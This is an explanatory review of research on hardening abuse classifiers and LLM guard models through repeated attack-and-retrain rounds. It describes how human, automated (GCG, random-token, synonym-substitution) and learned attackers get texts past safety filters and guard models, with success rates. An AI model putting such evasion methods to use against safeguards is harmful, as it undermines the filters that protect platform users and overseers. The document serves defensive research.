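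Keeping the failed attempts in the training data recovered much of the accuracy lost on ordinary questions. A model trained on a random sample of all attempts scored 5.4 points higher on SQuAD than one trained only on successful attacks, and only 0.6 points lower on the questions written to fool RoBERTa. Developers of abuse classifiers also have to decide what to do with attacks that the classifier caught. Dinan and colleagues trained only on messages the classifier had missed, while the four-round hate speech study also kept the ones it had caught.

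### Why one round and many rounds can disagree

Kaushik and colleagues never retrained the models their workers were trying to fool, so a worker who noticed that BERT struggled with arithmetic could keep asking arithmetic questions until the study ended. When researchers retrain the model every day, a trick soon stops earning bonuses and workers have to find another, so the combined data covers more kinds of error. The sentences Wallace and colleagues collected fit this account. Those written against the updated model were the least similar to one another, and their grammar grew more complex over the 20 rounds, which didn't happen in the other two groups.

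Retraining can't be the whole explanation, because attacks on the fixed model also beat ordinary data by the end. That group in effect took part in one very long round. The number of examples per passage probably mattered too. Wallace and colleagues collected around 700 sentences on each passage, while the set of questions that fooled BERT contained about three per passage. Hundreds of attacks are likely to cover much of a passage even if workers favour a few tricks, whereas three questions that exploit the same weakness leave most of it untouched.

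The studies' results also come from different test data. Wallace and colleagues measured their gain on new sentences about the passages they had trained on, and it disappeared on outside datasets. Most of the losses that Kaushik and colleagues found were on outside datasets. Neither result suggests that training on attacks written for one body of text makes a model better at reading in general. The studies still disagree about whether performance on outside datasets stays the same or falls, and prior training may explain some of the difference. The networks that Wallace and colleagues used had been trained on three large inference datasets before they were trained on any attacks. When Kaushik and colleagues added 23,100 existing questions to their training sets, training on attacks did as well as training on ordinary questions on more of the outside datasets.

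Attack-and-retrain loops for abuse classifiers have so far run for only a few rounds, and posts can be about a huge range of subjects. This makes the loops more like the question-answering study, so developers have reason to expect some loss of performance on ordinary posts and to measure it.

### An injury filter under attack

A project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, came closer to abuse classification and measured performance on ordinary text directly. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter for a language model that continues fan fiction. The model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, which a classifier had to block if it introduced an injury to a character. The researchers chose injuries as a harmless stand-in for catastrophic behaviour by a future AI system, and hoped to get the failure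 rate close to zero.

They trained the first classifier on 166,210 labelled story snippets, of which 10% contained injuries. Three rounds followed, each with a different kind of attack:

- In round 1, contractors wrote story snippets by hand. They could see the classifier's score change as they edited, and submitted a snippet when the score was low even though it described an injury. This gave 1,492 training examples.
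- In round 2, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' snippets. The researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier accepted, and people labelled them again, which added 12,514 examples.
- In round 3, contractors rewrote existing violent snippets with a software tool. It highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and listed plausible replacements, starting with those that lowered the score most. The tool used the classifier's gradients, so this was partly a white-box attack. It produced 4,904 examples.

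After each round, the researchers retrained the classifier on all the data so far, minus one original snippet for each new example, so that later classifiers didn't benefit simply from having more examples.

Contractors took longer to find snippets that fooled the classifier after it was retrained. With the tool, the average time rose from 13 minutes for the original classifier to 26 minutes for the final one. Without the tool, it rose from 20 to 44 minutes, although the margin of error on the 44-minute figure runs from 31 to 67 minutes. Snippets that fooled the final classifier usually fooled the earlier ones too, so most of its weaknesses were left over from before retraining rather than created by it.

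Three rounds of attacks did no visible harm to the classifier's performance on ordinary snippets, and brought no measurable improvement. Of 100,033 new snippets, 2,447 contained injuries. The original classifier missed two of these, and the later versions missed three, two and two. Because the original missed so few, even a test this large could hardly have detected an improvement.

These low numbers depend on an extremely strict threshold. The classifier blocked any sentence it gave more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury, and every version had a false positive rate of around 25%. This does little harm in a story generator, because the model can write another sentence, and human raters found the filtered stories about as good as unfiltered ones. A social media platform, however, couldn't remove a quarter of all acceptable posts.

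Longer attack times may also overstate the gain, because the successful attacks became milder. Contractors attacking the later classifiers tended to submit borderline cases, such as a sentence that only implied a character's father had died. When the researchers used the tool themselves, they found more blatant failures, partly because they tried different tactics. After publication, a member of the team took about 40 minutes to write a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The final classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%, low enough to let the sentence through.

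In a 2022 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 17), Daniel Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing". He said the gains were against the kinds of attack used in training and that the contractors had relied on a handful of similar strategies.

### Learning the attacker's style

The Redwood team later came to suspect that much of the measured gain had little to do with recognizing injuries. The classifier may have learned to detect signs that contractors had written or altered text to fool it, and to flag such text more readily. That would improve its results against the same contractors.

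The training data encouraged this, because only 10% of the original snippets contained injuries, compared with 62% of the tool-assisted rewrites. A classifier that could detect that a snippet came from the rewriting tool, perhaps from its odd choice of words, would be right to raise its estimate of an injury from 10% to 62% if it had no other information. In an abuse classifier, the same shortcut could produce false positives on harmless posts that resemble the annotators' writing and miss abuse from people who write differently.

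The team thought that more rounds might have prevented this. They had updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the rewriting tool, and many contractors repeated simple tactics that worked. The team predicted that a frequently retrained classifier would soon catch any attack with a recognisable style. Contractors would then have to write snippets that looked like ordinary stories, which the classifier could catch only by recognising the injury. The team did not carry out a longer run to test this.

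In Redwood's tests, attack times also doubled when contractors worked without the tool, so the classifier can't have learned only the tool's usual word substitutions. But its training data included snippets that contractors had written by hand, so it could also have learned their habits. The false positive rate on harmless rewrites would be a more direct check, because a classifier that relied on style would flag many of those too.

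In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) later used Redwood's data in an experiment that rules out learning from style, though they designed it for another purpose. They trained a classifier on ordinary story snippets while altering the numbers inside the network in whatever way most increased its errors, then tested it on the contractors' attacks. The classifier had never seen such attacks, so it couldn't have learned how the contractors wrote. The method improved the balance between accuracy on ordinary snippets and accuracy on attacks, but by only 1.1% more than a similar method that altered the network's representation of the input words. The researchers didn't compare it with a classifier trained on the attacks themselves, so the result can't show how much of Redwood's original gain came from style. They suggest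 that models' reliance on such shortcuts partly explains why adversarial training often fails against new attacks.

The 20-round experiment provides better evidence that a long loop can teach more than style. Specialists who had no model to fool and took no part in the crowdworkers' rounds wrote its test sentences, so a network that had only learned to recognise the crowdworkers' attacks would have gained little on them. The network trained on attacks against the updated model made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary sentences, so it had learned something about the task itself, at least as it applied to those ten passages.

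## Automated attacks on text classifiers over many rounds

Wallace and colleagues had to limit human attackers to ten fixed passages to complete 20 rounds. Automated attacks can continue for as long as the computing budget lasts, so they allow more rounds on larger collections of text. Howe and colleagues ran up to 60 rounds with one automated attack and up to 250 with a simpler one. *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (Howe, Zajac and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of this work, follows smaller classifiers over 10 and 30 rounds. Both versions compare classifiers of very different sizes, so they also provide evidence on whether attack success levels off at a lower rate for larger models.

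### Sixty rounds against an appended string

In the 2025 version, most of the classifiers came from Pythia, a family of language models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. These models all learned from the same text by the same procedure, so they differ mainly in size. The researchers trained each one further on six tasks, including detecting spam, judging whether a film review is positive, and deciding in which of two conversations a chatbot behaves more harmlessly. The harmlessness task is the closest to abuse classification, but it was also one of the hardest. No model reached 75% accuracy on the unattacked pairs, compared with more than 85% on spam and film reviews.

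The main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), is a white-box program that appends ten tokens to a text. It starts with arbitrary tokens and improves them one at a time. The simpler program repeatedly draws ten random tokens until the classifier makes a mistake or the budget runs out. The researchers assumed that these strings don't change the correct label, and checked a random sample by hand.

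Each round added 200 attacked examples to a pool. The researchers then trained the current classifier on 1,000 examples, drawing up to 800 from the pool and the rest from 20,000 clean texts. In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk about this work, co-author Gleave (2024) explains that a classifier trained without clean examples forgets how to do its original task.

The training set contains 200 attacked examples in round 1, 400 in round 2, 600 in round 3 and 800 from round 4 on. The draw from the pool favours recent examples and those with a high loss, so it dilutes the newest attacks less than ordinary cumulative training does. The researchers rank the pool by recency and by loss, then average the two ranks. An example's weight halves for about every 140 places it falls, so one 1,400 places down has about a thousandth of the weight of the one at the top. After 60 rounds the pool holds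 12,000 examples, and those from the first few rounds almost never return. This could cause forgetting if attackers changed their methods, but the program uses the same method throughout.

Unlike attackers that are trained models, the program doesn't learn from one round to the next. The researchers instead raised the number of GCG search steps from 8 at the start of a run to 64 at the end, because classifiers in the later rounds had become so resistant that an attack of fixed strength hardly ever succeeded.

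Attack success fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds on several tasks, and later to below 5%. Accuracy on clean text held steady or improved during training against GCG, but accuracy doesn't separate false positives from missed cases. The long runs all used small models because Howe and colleagues spent similar amounts of computation on each size: 60 rounds for the smallest classifier, eight for those with about a billion parameters, and five for the largest.

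### The 10-round and 30-round curves

The 2024 version shows more simply how the gains level off, because the attack kept the same strength throughout. The researchers started with 2,000 clean examples, added 200 attacked ones per round, and trained on all of them. They repeated this three times for each of six classifiers, the largest with 909 million parameters. The gains diminished as training went on. Larger classifiers became robust in fewer rounds and appeared to settle at a lower attack success rate.

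The flat ends of these curves are hard to interpret. By round 30, the 200 newest attacks made up only 2.5% of the training data, which can flatten a curve by itself. The researchers also tested on only 200 examples. If the attack succeeds on four of them, the measured rate is 2%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points, so a slow improvement over the last ten rounds would be difficult to see.

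A classifier with 17.6 million parameters was more robust after eight rounds than one with 44.7 million after four. Howe and colleagues calculate that the smaller one also took about 9% less compute to train, not counting the search for attacks. In the 2025 version of the paper, classifiers of all sizes within a family improved at similar rates from different starting points, and the larger Pythia models kept their initial lead.

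### The cost of defence and attack

An attack success rate below 5% applies only to an attacker with a particular budget. Howe and colleagues found that success rises smoothly as attackers spend more computation, against adversarially trained classifiers as well as undefended ones. They describe the relationship with the formula

ρ/(1 − ρ) = cκᵃ

where ρ is the attack success rate, κ is the attacker's computation, and c and a are constants fitted for each classifier. The left side is the odds of success. Suppose that a = 1, a value chosen here for illustration. Ten times the computation then multiplies the odds by ten, so a success rate of 5% becomes about 34%. On this formula, no finite budget marks the point where attacks stop improving. A plateau measured with one budget can sit much higher with another.

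To compare the two sides, the researchers plotted the computation that GCG needs per input for a 2% success rate against the total computation spent on adversarial training, including the search for training attacks. Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line with slope s means that

A = kTˢ

where A is the attack computation, T is the training computation and k is a constant. A slope of 1 would mean that doubling the training also doubles the cost of an attack. The measured slopes were below 1, so the attacker's costs rose more slowly than the defender's.

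The following example assumes a slope of 0.5 and uses invented units of computation.

| Training computation | Attack computation per input | Training divided by attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000,000,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

The classifier becomes more robust from each row to the next, because the attacker needs ten times as much computation to reach the same success rate. But the developer needs a hundred times as much computation for training. Doubling the computation an attack needs would take four times the training. A chart that shows only the attacker's computation would look like steady progress for the defence, even as the attacker's advantage in computation grew.

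Gleave had earlier described the relationship as proportional, so doubling the training doubled the resources an attack needed. Even so, he said defenders had to use orders of magnitude more resources than attackers. The slopes in the 2025 version imply that this gap widens as training continues.

The comparison is between training the classifier once and generating a separate attack for each input, which matters for a platform that faces many attacks. At a 2% success rate, an attacker has to try about 50 inputs for each success. In the first row of the example, one successful post takes about 50,000 units, so 20 successful posts take as many units as the training. In the last row, it takes 2,000 successful posts to match the training. These figures assume that each string works only once, and an attacker who could reuse one would need far fewer units per success. GCG also needs the classifier's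 gradients, which people posting on a platform don't normally have.

### Whether larger models could change the balance

Howe and colleagues suggest that larger, adversarially trained models might give the defence the advantage in the long run, although attackers have it at every size tested so far. The slope describes the effect of training one classifier for longer, but a developer can also switch to a larger model. Every step of the attack requires running the classifier, so it takes more computation against a larger one. On spam, film reviews and the two tasks that compare conversations, extra attack computation also generally increased attackers' success less against the larger Pythia models. The defence could eventually gain the advantage if these effects increased the computation needed for an attack faster than the computation needed for training.

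Evidence is mixed on how model size affects what an attacker gains from extra computation. On two artificial tasks, comparing passwords and comparing the lengths of words, model size made little difference to GCG's gains. With BEAST, a faster attack that takes its candidate tokens from a separate language model, larger models tended to be worse at limiting the attacker's gains on spam. Gleave thought the balance between attacker and defender hardly changed with size, since larger models are harder but also more valuable to exploit.

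Without adversarial training, larger models are not reliably more robust. According to Gleave, GCG's success rate on spam fell from around 90% to 10%, but this took a thousandfold increase in parameters, and some other tasks showed little trend. In the 2024 version, starting from a slightly different copy of the same pretrained model could change robustness as much as a tenfold difference in size. Image classifiers also gain robustness slowly from scale. A small text classifier trained on attacks was more robust than a large one trained only on clean data, so developers have more to gain at first from attack-and-retrain rounds than from using a larger model.

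### Other attacks and other positions

Much of the protection carried over to similar attacks. Classifiers of every size became more resistant to GCG with 128 search steps after training against GCG with up to 64. The training also helped against BEAST, which was weaker than GCG at the settings the researchers used.

Transfer from the random-token attack to GCG was less consistent. In the 2024 version, GCG's success rate against classifiers with more than 100 million parameters fell below 25% after four rounds of training on random strings. Against smaller classifiers, it was still near 70% after ten rounds. The 2025 version reports the opposite pattern, with smaller models gaining more. Its small models trained for many more rounds, which might explain the reversal. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models use simple rules to recognise an attack, so seeing enough texts with strange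 endings is enough to improve them. Larger models seem to need stronger attacks to learn from.

A classifier that has only learned to flag strange endings offers little protection if the attacker puts the string elsewhere. The researchers tested whether the protection carried over by inserting the ten tokens 90% of the way through the text or at its beginning. It did so only partly, and in some cases not at all. Even the smallest classifiers coped with the string inside the text on the spam task, but a half-billion-parameter model from a second family, Qwen2.5, did not on the harmlessness task. Gleave reports that larger models generally handled the change of position better, which he considers a reason to use them.

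All of these attacks still insert a short, optimised string. Moving the string alone undid much of the robustness gained over dozens of rounds, so a plateau against appended strings is very weak evidence of how well a classifier would handle paraphrase, sarcasm or a new code word.

A filter that looks for improbable text would have been unreliable at detecting BEAST attacks, although it can check for the string anywhere in a text. Such filters usually measure perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns the words low probability. The researchers calculated it for 21 texts before and after an attack. Average perplexity rose in only nine, and the highest value within a text rose in only two. Ordinary texts also varied so much that any fixed cut-off would have missed many attacks or flagged many harmless texts.

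### One round with altered toxic tweets

Attacks that alter the wording of toxic posts are closer to what abuse classifiers face. *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that replaces words in a toxic text with near-synonyms or changes their spelling until a classifier accepts the text. It succeeded on about 99% of the toxic comments caught by two classifiers trained on Wikipedia discussions, and on 72% of those caught by a classifier for offensive and hateful tweets.

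The researchers then did one round of retraining on the tweet classifier, training one version on tweets altered by the same attack and another on tweets altered by five other attacks. They attacked each new version from scratch.

| Training data | Attack success rate | Macro F1 on unaltered tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Original tweets | 72.2% | 73.0 |
| Original tweets and the same attack | 11.2% | 73.8 |
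| Original tweets and five other attacks | 6.1% | 68.5 |

The average number of queries per attack also rose, from 48 against the original classifier to 75 after training on the same attack and 78 after training on the other five. The classifier trained on the other five had not seen the test attack, yet it did better than the one trained on it. Bespalov and colleagues think that the held-out attack may share patterns with the five used in training. The success rate may also make this classifier look more robust than it is. The rate counts only toxic tweets that the classifier caught before the attack, so it leaves out any that the classifier now misses without one, and the average share of each class that it recognised fell from 71.0% to 64.1%.

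Automatic checks on similarity and parts of speech decided which changes were valid. In one published example, the program replaces an obscene description of a concert tour with "lousy" and counts the attack as a success because the classifier labels the result benign. A reader might also consider it benign, so some of the altered tweets used for retraining may have had the wrong label. The researchers retrained only once, so their results show a large gain from one round but not whether further rounds would help.

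### Retraining compared with switching off part of the network

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, compared two kinds of retraining with a defence that needs none. They tested the networks BERT and RoBERTa on Jigsaw, a dataset of comments written by people, and ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-generated statements about minority groups. For adversarial training, they shifted the numbers that represent each word in the direction that most increased the loss. For augmentation, they added altered texts to the training data. The third defence suppresses attention heads, the components that pass information between words. The researchers switched off each of a network's 144 heads in turn, then disabled the two whose absence most improved its answers on attacked texts.

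Each cell below gives accuracy on clean text followed by accuracy on attacked text, in per cent.

| Defence | BERT, Jigsaw | RoBERTa, Jigsaw | BERT, ToxiGen | RoBERTa, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 / 0.0 | 94.5 / 0.0 | 82.3 / 0.2 | 86.2 / 0.0 |
| Two heads suppressed | 94.7 / 66.0 | 93.9 / 73.1 | 81.4 / 29.1 | 85.5 / 29.8 |
| Adversarial training | 95.0 / 42.7 | 94.9 / 69.0 | 83.2 / 35.0 | 86.9 / 38.7 |
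| Augmentation | 88.7 / 65.8 | 83.6 / 59.1 | 82.9 / 45.3 | 86.5 / 58.9 |

Head suppression looks best on Jigsaw, and augmentation is clearly best on ToxiGen. But the Jigsaw figures are weak evidence about disguised abuse. Only 583 of the 7,400 Jigsaw comments that the researchers attacked were toxic, and 5,026 attacks on BERT succeeded, so most of the successful attacks altered acceptable comments until BERT flagged them.

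A further test varied the share of toxic comments, which helps separate the two kinds of error. Suppression raised RoBERTa's accuracy on attacked Jigsaw comments by 87.1 percentage points when 10% of them were toxic, but by only 9.9 points when 90% were. Because accuracy on a mixed set is a weighted average, these figures imply a gain of about 97 points on acceptable comments and almost none on toxic ones. The same calculation for unaltered text implies a loss of about 41 points on toxic comments. Suppression made RoBERTa flag fewer comments, which corrected false positives but did not protect against people disguising abuse.

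Augmentation had the opposite drawback on Jigsaw, where it made RoBERTa wrongly flag more acceptable comments. Clean accuracy fell to 83.6% on a test set in which 7.9% of comments were toxic. Even if the classifier missed every toxic comment, it must have wrongly flagged at least 9% of the acceptable ones. The original classifier wrongly flagged at most 6%. On ToxiGen, augmentation did not reduce overall clean accuracy, so the harm from a round of retraining depends heavily on the data.

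Adversarial training was unstable on Jigsaw. BERT's accuracy on attacked comments reached 42.7% after three passes through the training data, then dropped to 10.9% after the fourth. RoBERTa's dropped from 69.0% to 12.4% after its second pass. The table shows only the best pass. The training loss kept falling during the collapse and clean accuracy fell by less than two points, so developers watching only those measures could easily have missed it. Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute the collapse to the networks' reliance on a single head, and found none on ToxiGen.

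Furniturewala and Zubiaga ran no repeated attack-and-retrain rounds. They scored the defences on stored attacks that had fooled the original classifiers, and report no fresh attacks on the defended versions. Their experiment with Llama Guard 2, a guard model with eight billion parameters, suggests that attacks built against a model directly can succeed far more often than attacks built for other models. Attacks built for BERT and RoBERTa on ToxiGen fooled Llama Guard 2 14.6% and 8.3% of the time, respectively, while direct attacks using its own gradients succeeded on 80.5% of the statements.

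## Training the attacker and the guard model together

The attack programs in these experiments run the same search in every round. Human attackers learn from their failures, but they are slow and expensive. Developers can combine speed with learning by training a language model to write the attacks. Several projects now train such an attacker and a defender against each other, and a few have tested whether this training converges.

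### How the two models take turns

Developers usually hold one model fixed while they train the other. The attacker rewrites a harmful request, the defender responds, and a judge (usually a third language model) decides whether the attack succeeded. Training makes the attacker more likely to write text like its successful attacks. The developers then freeze the attacker and train the defender on the new attacks, along with harmless requests so it doesn't learn to reject everything.

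In the basic loop, only the classifier had parameters to update. Now the attacker has its own, φ, and each round contains two training steps:

φₜ = TrainAttacker(φₜ₋₁, against θₜ₋₁)

θₜ = TrainDefender(θₜ₋₁, on attacks from φₜ and harmless requests)

Ge, Zhou and colleagues introduced an early example, MART, in 2023. Over four rounds, they trained one language model to write attacks and another to answer them safely. In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) class MART among methods whose attackers were still partly fixed or worked offline. Their own method updates both models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of what it writes.

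Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trains an attacker with the same algorithm, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The attacker writes 16 versions of an attack on the same request. A success earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0. The algorithm then calculates an advantage for each version:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/σ

Here rᵢ is the version's reward, and r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four of the 16 versions succeed, each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes versions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

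If all 16 versions fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that request. A flat curve near zero can therefore mean that the attacker has stopped learning because the defender blocks everything it currently writes, even if a different attack would get through. In Tava's runs, the share of groups that gave the attacker a training signal rose from 39% at the start to 89% by the end.

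### Guard models and answering models

Wen and colleagues train the chatbot that replies to the user, rather than an abuse classifier. They reward it for safe replies, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. The attacker's reward is the negative of the chatbot's, plus a small bonus for using the right format. On one set of disguised harmful requests, attack success against a chatbot with seven billion parameters fell from 36.5% to 2.3%. The same guard model, Qwen3Guard, supplied the training rewards and scored this test, so part of the gain may come from the chatbot learning what Qwen3Guard accepts.

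Attack success rates against guard models and chatbots aren't comparable because success is defined differently for each. An attack on a guard model succeeds when the guard labels a harmful request as acceptable. An attack on a chatbot succeeds only if the chatbot gives a harmful answer. If the chatbot misunderstands a disguised request and gives a useless reply, that counts as a successful defence even though the chatbot never recognised the harm.

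Training the chatbot can also affect its other abilities. In the same study, the rate at which a judge preferred the 14-billion-parameter version's answers to those of a reference model fell from 38.1% to 31.0%, though that version's scores on most other tests barely changed. Developers can retrain a separate guard without changing the chatbot, and can place the same guard in front of several chatbots.

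*EvoDefense* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that falls between these designs. A small classifier screens each request and sends those it classifies as safe straight to the chatbot. For the rest, a guard model writes instructions that summarise the task, point out the risks and tell the chatbot how to respond. Another model scores the chatbot's reply from 1 to 10, and the guard tries again if the score is low. The developers later train the guard on pairs of instructions, one that led to a high score and one to a low score.

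Five attacks succeeded between 39.7% and 59.1% of the time against the chatbot Qwen-7B alone, but at most 8.1% of the time with this system in front of it. The researchers generated these attacks against the undefended chatbot, so the result doesn't show how well the system resists an attacker who can probe it. Better instructions from the guard also can't help when the first classifier wrongly passes a harmful request.

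Some systems do not change any model parameters. In *RvB*, the guard gains new written rules after each round. FORK, by Man and colleagues, gives both the attacker and the guard a library of short written lessons, which a language model revises after reviewing their successes and failures. These libraries are easy to inspect and to move to another model. But the model that applies them does not get better at understanding language, which may limit how much the attacker and guard can improve.

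### Teaching a guard to see past the disguise

A guard trained on disguised harmful requests may learn to flag any disguised request, harmful or not. The Redwood team suspected that its injury filter had similarly learned to recognise the contractors' writing. In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this problem by having the attacker disguise harmless requests as well. The attacker succeeds if the guard passes a harmful request or flags a harmless one.

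The guard starts as Qwen3Guard, with eight billion parameters. For each training request x, the attacker makes up to 20 attempts and stops at the first that the guard gets wrong. If none works, the last attempt goes into the training data anyway. A separate language model discards disguises that have changed the task or its correct label. The guard then learns by minimising

L(θ) = E[ℓ(g(x̃), y)] + λE[ℓ(g(x), y)]

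where x̃ is the disguised request, g is the guard's output and y is the correct label. The loss ℓ is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the guard gives to the correct label. The first term covers disguised requests and the second covers the originals, so that the guard doesn't get worse at ordinary text. The researchers set λ to 1, which gives the two terms equal weight.

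The following invented figures show how the loss works.

| Request | Guard's probability of "harmful" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, original | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Harmful, disguised | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| Harmless, original | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Harmless, disguised | 0.70 | 1.20 |

If the guard becomes more suspicious of every disguised request, its loss falls on the harmful ones but rises on the harmless ones. To reduce both losses, it has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones despite the disguise. The mix of training data strengthens this effect. Each of the 20 rounds uses 500 examples, 250 of them disguised, and 225 of the disguised ones are harmless, so a guard that flagged every disguised request would be wrong on 90% of them.

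The finished guard caught an average of 95.0% of harmful requests across nine test collections, compared with 84.7% for Qwen3Guard. It allowed nearly all the questions in six ordinary test sets, but only 80.0% of the harmless requests in a set designed to provoke false positives.

Qi and colleagues then removed parts of the training data to measure their effect. Without disguised harmless requests, the pass rate on that difficult set fell from 80.0% to 59.0%, and with no harmless requests at all, it fell to 25.0%. Both changes made the guard catch more harmful requests, so developers who measured only attack success would have chosen the worse guards.

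In this system, each round starts with the previous round's guard and trains it only on the 500 new examples. The guard could therefore get worse at detecting earlier attacks, and its score against the newest attacker wouldn't reveal this.

### Reading an all-against-all table

Researchers can detect forgetting by saving a copy of the attacker and the guard after every round and testing each saved attacker against each saved guard. The results form a table with a row for each attacker and a column for each guard. Attack success varies along a row only because the guard changes, and down a column only because the attacker changes.

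The training loop records attack success only when an attacker faces the guard it trained against. These results are in bold on the diagonal of the tables below, which show invented attack success rates in per cent.

| Case | Attacker | Guard 1 | Guard 2 | Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides improve | 1 | **40** | 25 | 15 |
| | 2 | 60 | **40** | 25 |
| | 3 | 75 | 60 | **40** |
| The two sides cycle | 1 | **40** | 5 | 40 |
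| | 2 | 5 | **40** | 5 |
| | 3 | 40 | 5 | **40** |
| The attacker weakens | 1 | **40** | 40 | 40 |
| | 2 | 20 | **20** | 20 |
| | 3 | 10 | 10 | **10** |

In the first two cases, the loop records 40% attack success in every round. When both sides improve, success falls along every row and rises down every column. The newest guard is much better than the original, but the flat diagonal doesn't show this. In the cycling case, attacker 1 fails against guard 2 but does as well against guard 3 as it did against guard 1, because retraining has erased guard 2's defense against it.

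The flat rows in the third case show that the guard hasn't improved at all. The diagonal looks best in this case, falling from 40% to 10%, only because the attacker has become worse. Training may have gone wrong, or the attacker may have dropped the methods that used to work. Anyone who still uses attacker 1's methods will succeed 40% of the time against the latest guard.

Testing the saved attackers against a frozen copy of the original classifier fills only the first column, which shows whether attackers have become stronger or weaker. Researchers need the rows to check whether new guards still resist old attacks. The full table takes more testing, since ten saved versions of each model make 100 pairings. It also doesn't measure how guards handle attacks that no saved attacker uses. The attackers usually descend from the same model, so they may all miss the same attacks.

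### Where the gains level off

Man and colleagues report the clearest plateau. Their guard checks each action that an AI agent proposes, such as a bank transfer. Each of their 65 training scenarios pairs a harmful goal with a legitimate task in the same setting. The attacker has five attempts at the harmful goal and adapts after reading each rejection message from the guard.

The researchers updated the attacker and the guard four times each, then tested every attacker version against every guard version. Most of the drop in average attack success came with the first guard update, and the rate levelled off at 32.7–37.5% after the second. With no attacker present, the agent completed between 81.5% and 85.6% of legitimate tasks under every guard version, so the guard wasn't simply becoming stricter. The researchers chose the guard from the second update as their finished system.

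In the rest of the table, each new attacker did slightly better than its predecessor against the current guard. The third attacker did best against the original guard and the first two updates, but the second did best against the guard from the third update. If attackers had improved steadily, the newest would have done best against every guard. Instead, an older attacker regained an advantage, which suggests some cycling, though the evidence is weak because it comes from 65 scenarios and one training run.

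The design should already reduce cycling because each side trains against a weighted mix of saved opponents, chosen to expose its current weaknesses. This is similar to a mixed strategy in game theory. In a comparison run that always used the latest opponent instead, attack success on a separate set of scenarios was 36.2%, compared with 31.1% for the full method.

In those separate scenarios, attacks succeeded 95.0% of the time with no guard. A guard with no learned lessons reduced this to 39.3% if it explained its rejections, and to 30.3% if it gave only a fixed message. After the loop, the guard that explained its rejections let 31.1% of attacks succeed, so training made it about as hard to beat as the untrained guard with a fixed message, but no harder. The main benefit of training was that the agent completed 68.4% of legitimate tasks under attack, compared with 58.6% when the untrained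 guard gave a fixed message.

The plateau also depended on which guard model used the lessons. When the researchers switched the guard model to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and kept the same library, attack success fell from 31.1% to 22.1% without another round of training, so the loop had reached a limit for one combination of model and method.

In *RvB*, the guard was still improving when the experiment stopped after four rounds. It blocked none of the attacks at first and 45% of them in the fourth round, while the average number of turns the attacker needed to succeed rose from 1.50 to 11.09. The paper describes this result as convergence to a "practical equilibrium", but four rounds are too few to support that description because both measures were still rising.

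In tests across rounds, later versions of the guard blocked more of the attacks from every earlier round, so the guard had improved and its new rules hadn't undone the old ones. A test on one public benchmark was less informative, because the original guard already blocked 96% of the prompts and the final version blocked 99%. A guard can block nearly every attack on an existing list and still lose more than half the time to an attacker that adapts to it.

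Wen and colleagues also interpret their results as an equilibrium. They tested saved versions of the attacker against saved versions of the chatbot on 320 harmful requests. The attacker improved early on, then its progress slowed as the chatbot adapted. This is evidence of a plateau between those two models, but the chatbot could still have had weaknesses that this attacker wasn't capable of exploiting.

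In the DARWIN experiment, both sides kept improving. Qi and colleagues saved attackers and guards at seven stages and tested all 49 pairings. Later attackers did better against early guards, with one reaching 84% against the first saved guard. Later guards also resisted early attackers better, which is reassuring because training was not cumulative and the guard could have forgotten those attacks.

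### How much a learning attacker adds

Training two models takes more compute than training a guard once on a fixed collection of attacks. Qi and colleagues compared several versions of their guard, each trained with the same budget and number of examples.

| Source of training attacks | Average share of harmful requests caught |
|---|---|
| Fixed dataset from the final attacker | 89.6% |
| Early attacker, producing new attacks each round | 90.3% |
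| Final attacker, producing new attacks each round | 92.5% |
| Attacker that keeps evolving, without feedback from the current guard | 91.7% |
| Attacker that keeps evolving, with feedback from the current guard | 95.0% |

The starting guard caught 84.7%, so training on the fixed dataset produced nearly half of the total gain. The rest came from making new attacks against the current guard and letting the attacker respond to it. These scores come from fixed test collections, so they don't measure how hard each guard is for a new attacker to beat.

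Man and colleagues also found a benefit from training the attacker along with the guard. Attack success on the separate scenarios was 31.1% with the full method and 35.8% when the guard trained against an attacker that never learned.

Wen and colleagues got different results. On one set of disguised harmful requests, attacks succeeded 12.7% of the time against the chatbot trained with a frozen attacker and 19.8% of the time against the fully co-trained one. But the chatbot trained with a frozen attacker answered only 81.2% of a set of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, while the co-trained one answered 94.5%. Training the attacker seems to have helped the chatbot balance the two kinds of error, but it didn't make the chatbot harder to attack on this test.

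### Attackers that lose their variety

A reward for success gives an attacker no reason to keep several methods when one works best. Tava measured how this affects the variety of attacks over 12 rounds. In each round, the attacker trained twice and the defender, a small chatbot, trained once. After each of its updates, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests it had not trained on.

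The measure of variety uses a separate model that represents each text as a list of numbers, so that similar texts are close together. Let d_b(u) be the average distance between attacks on request b after update u, and d_b(0) the same average for the untrained attacker. Diversity retention is then

R(u) = Σ_b d_b(u) / Σ_b d_b(0)

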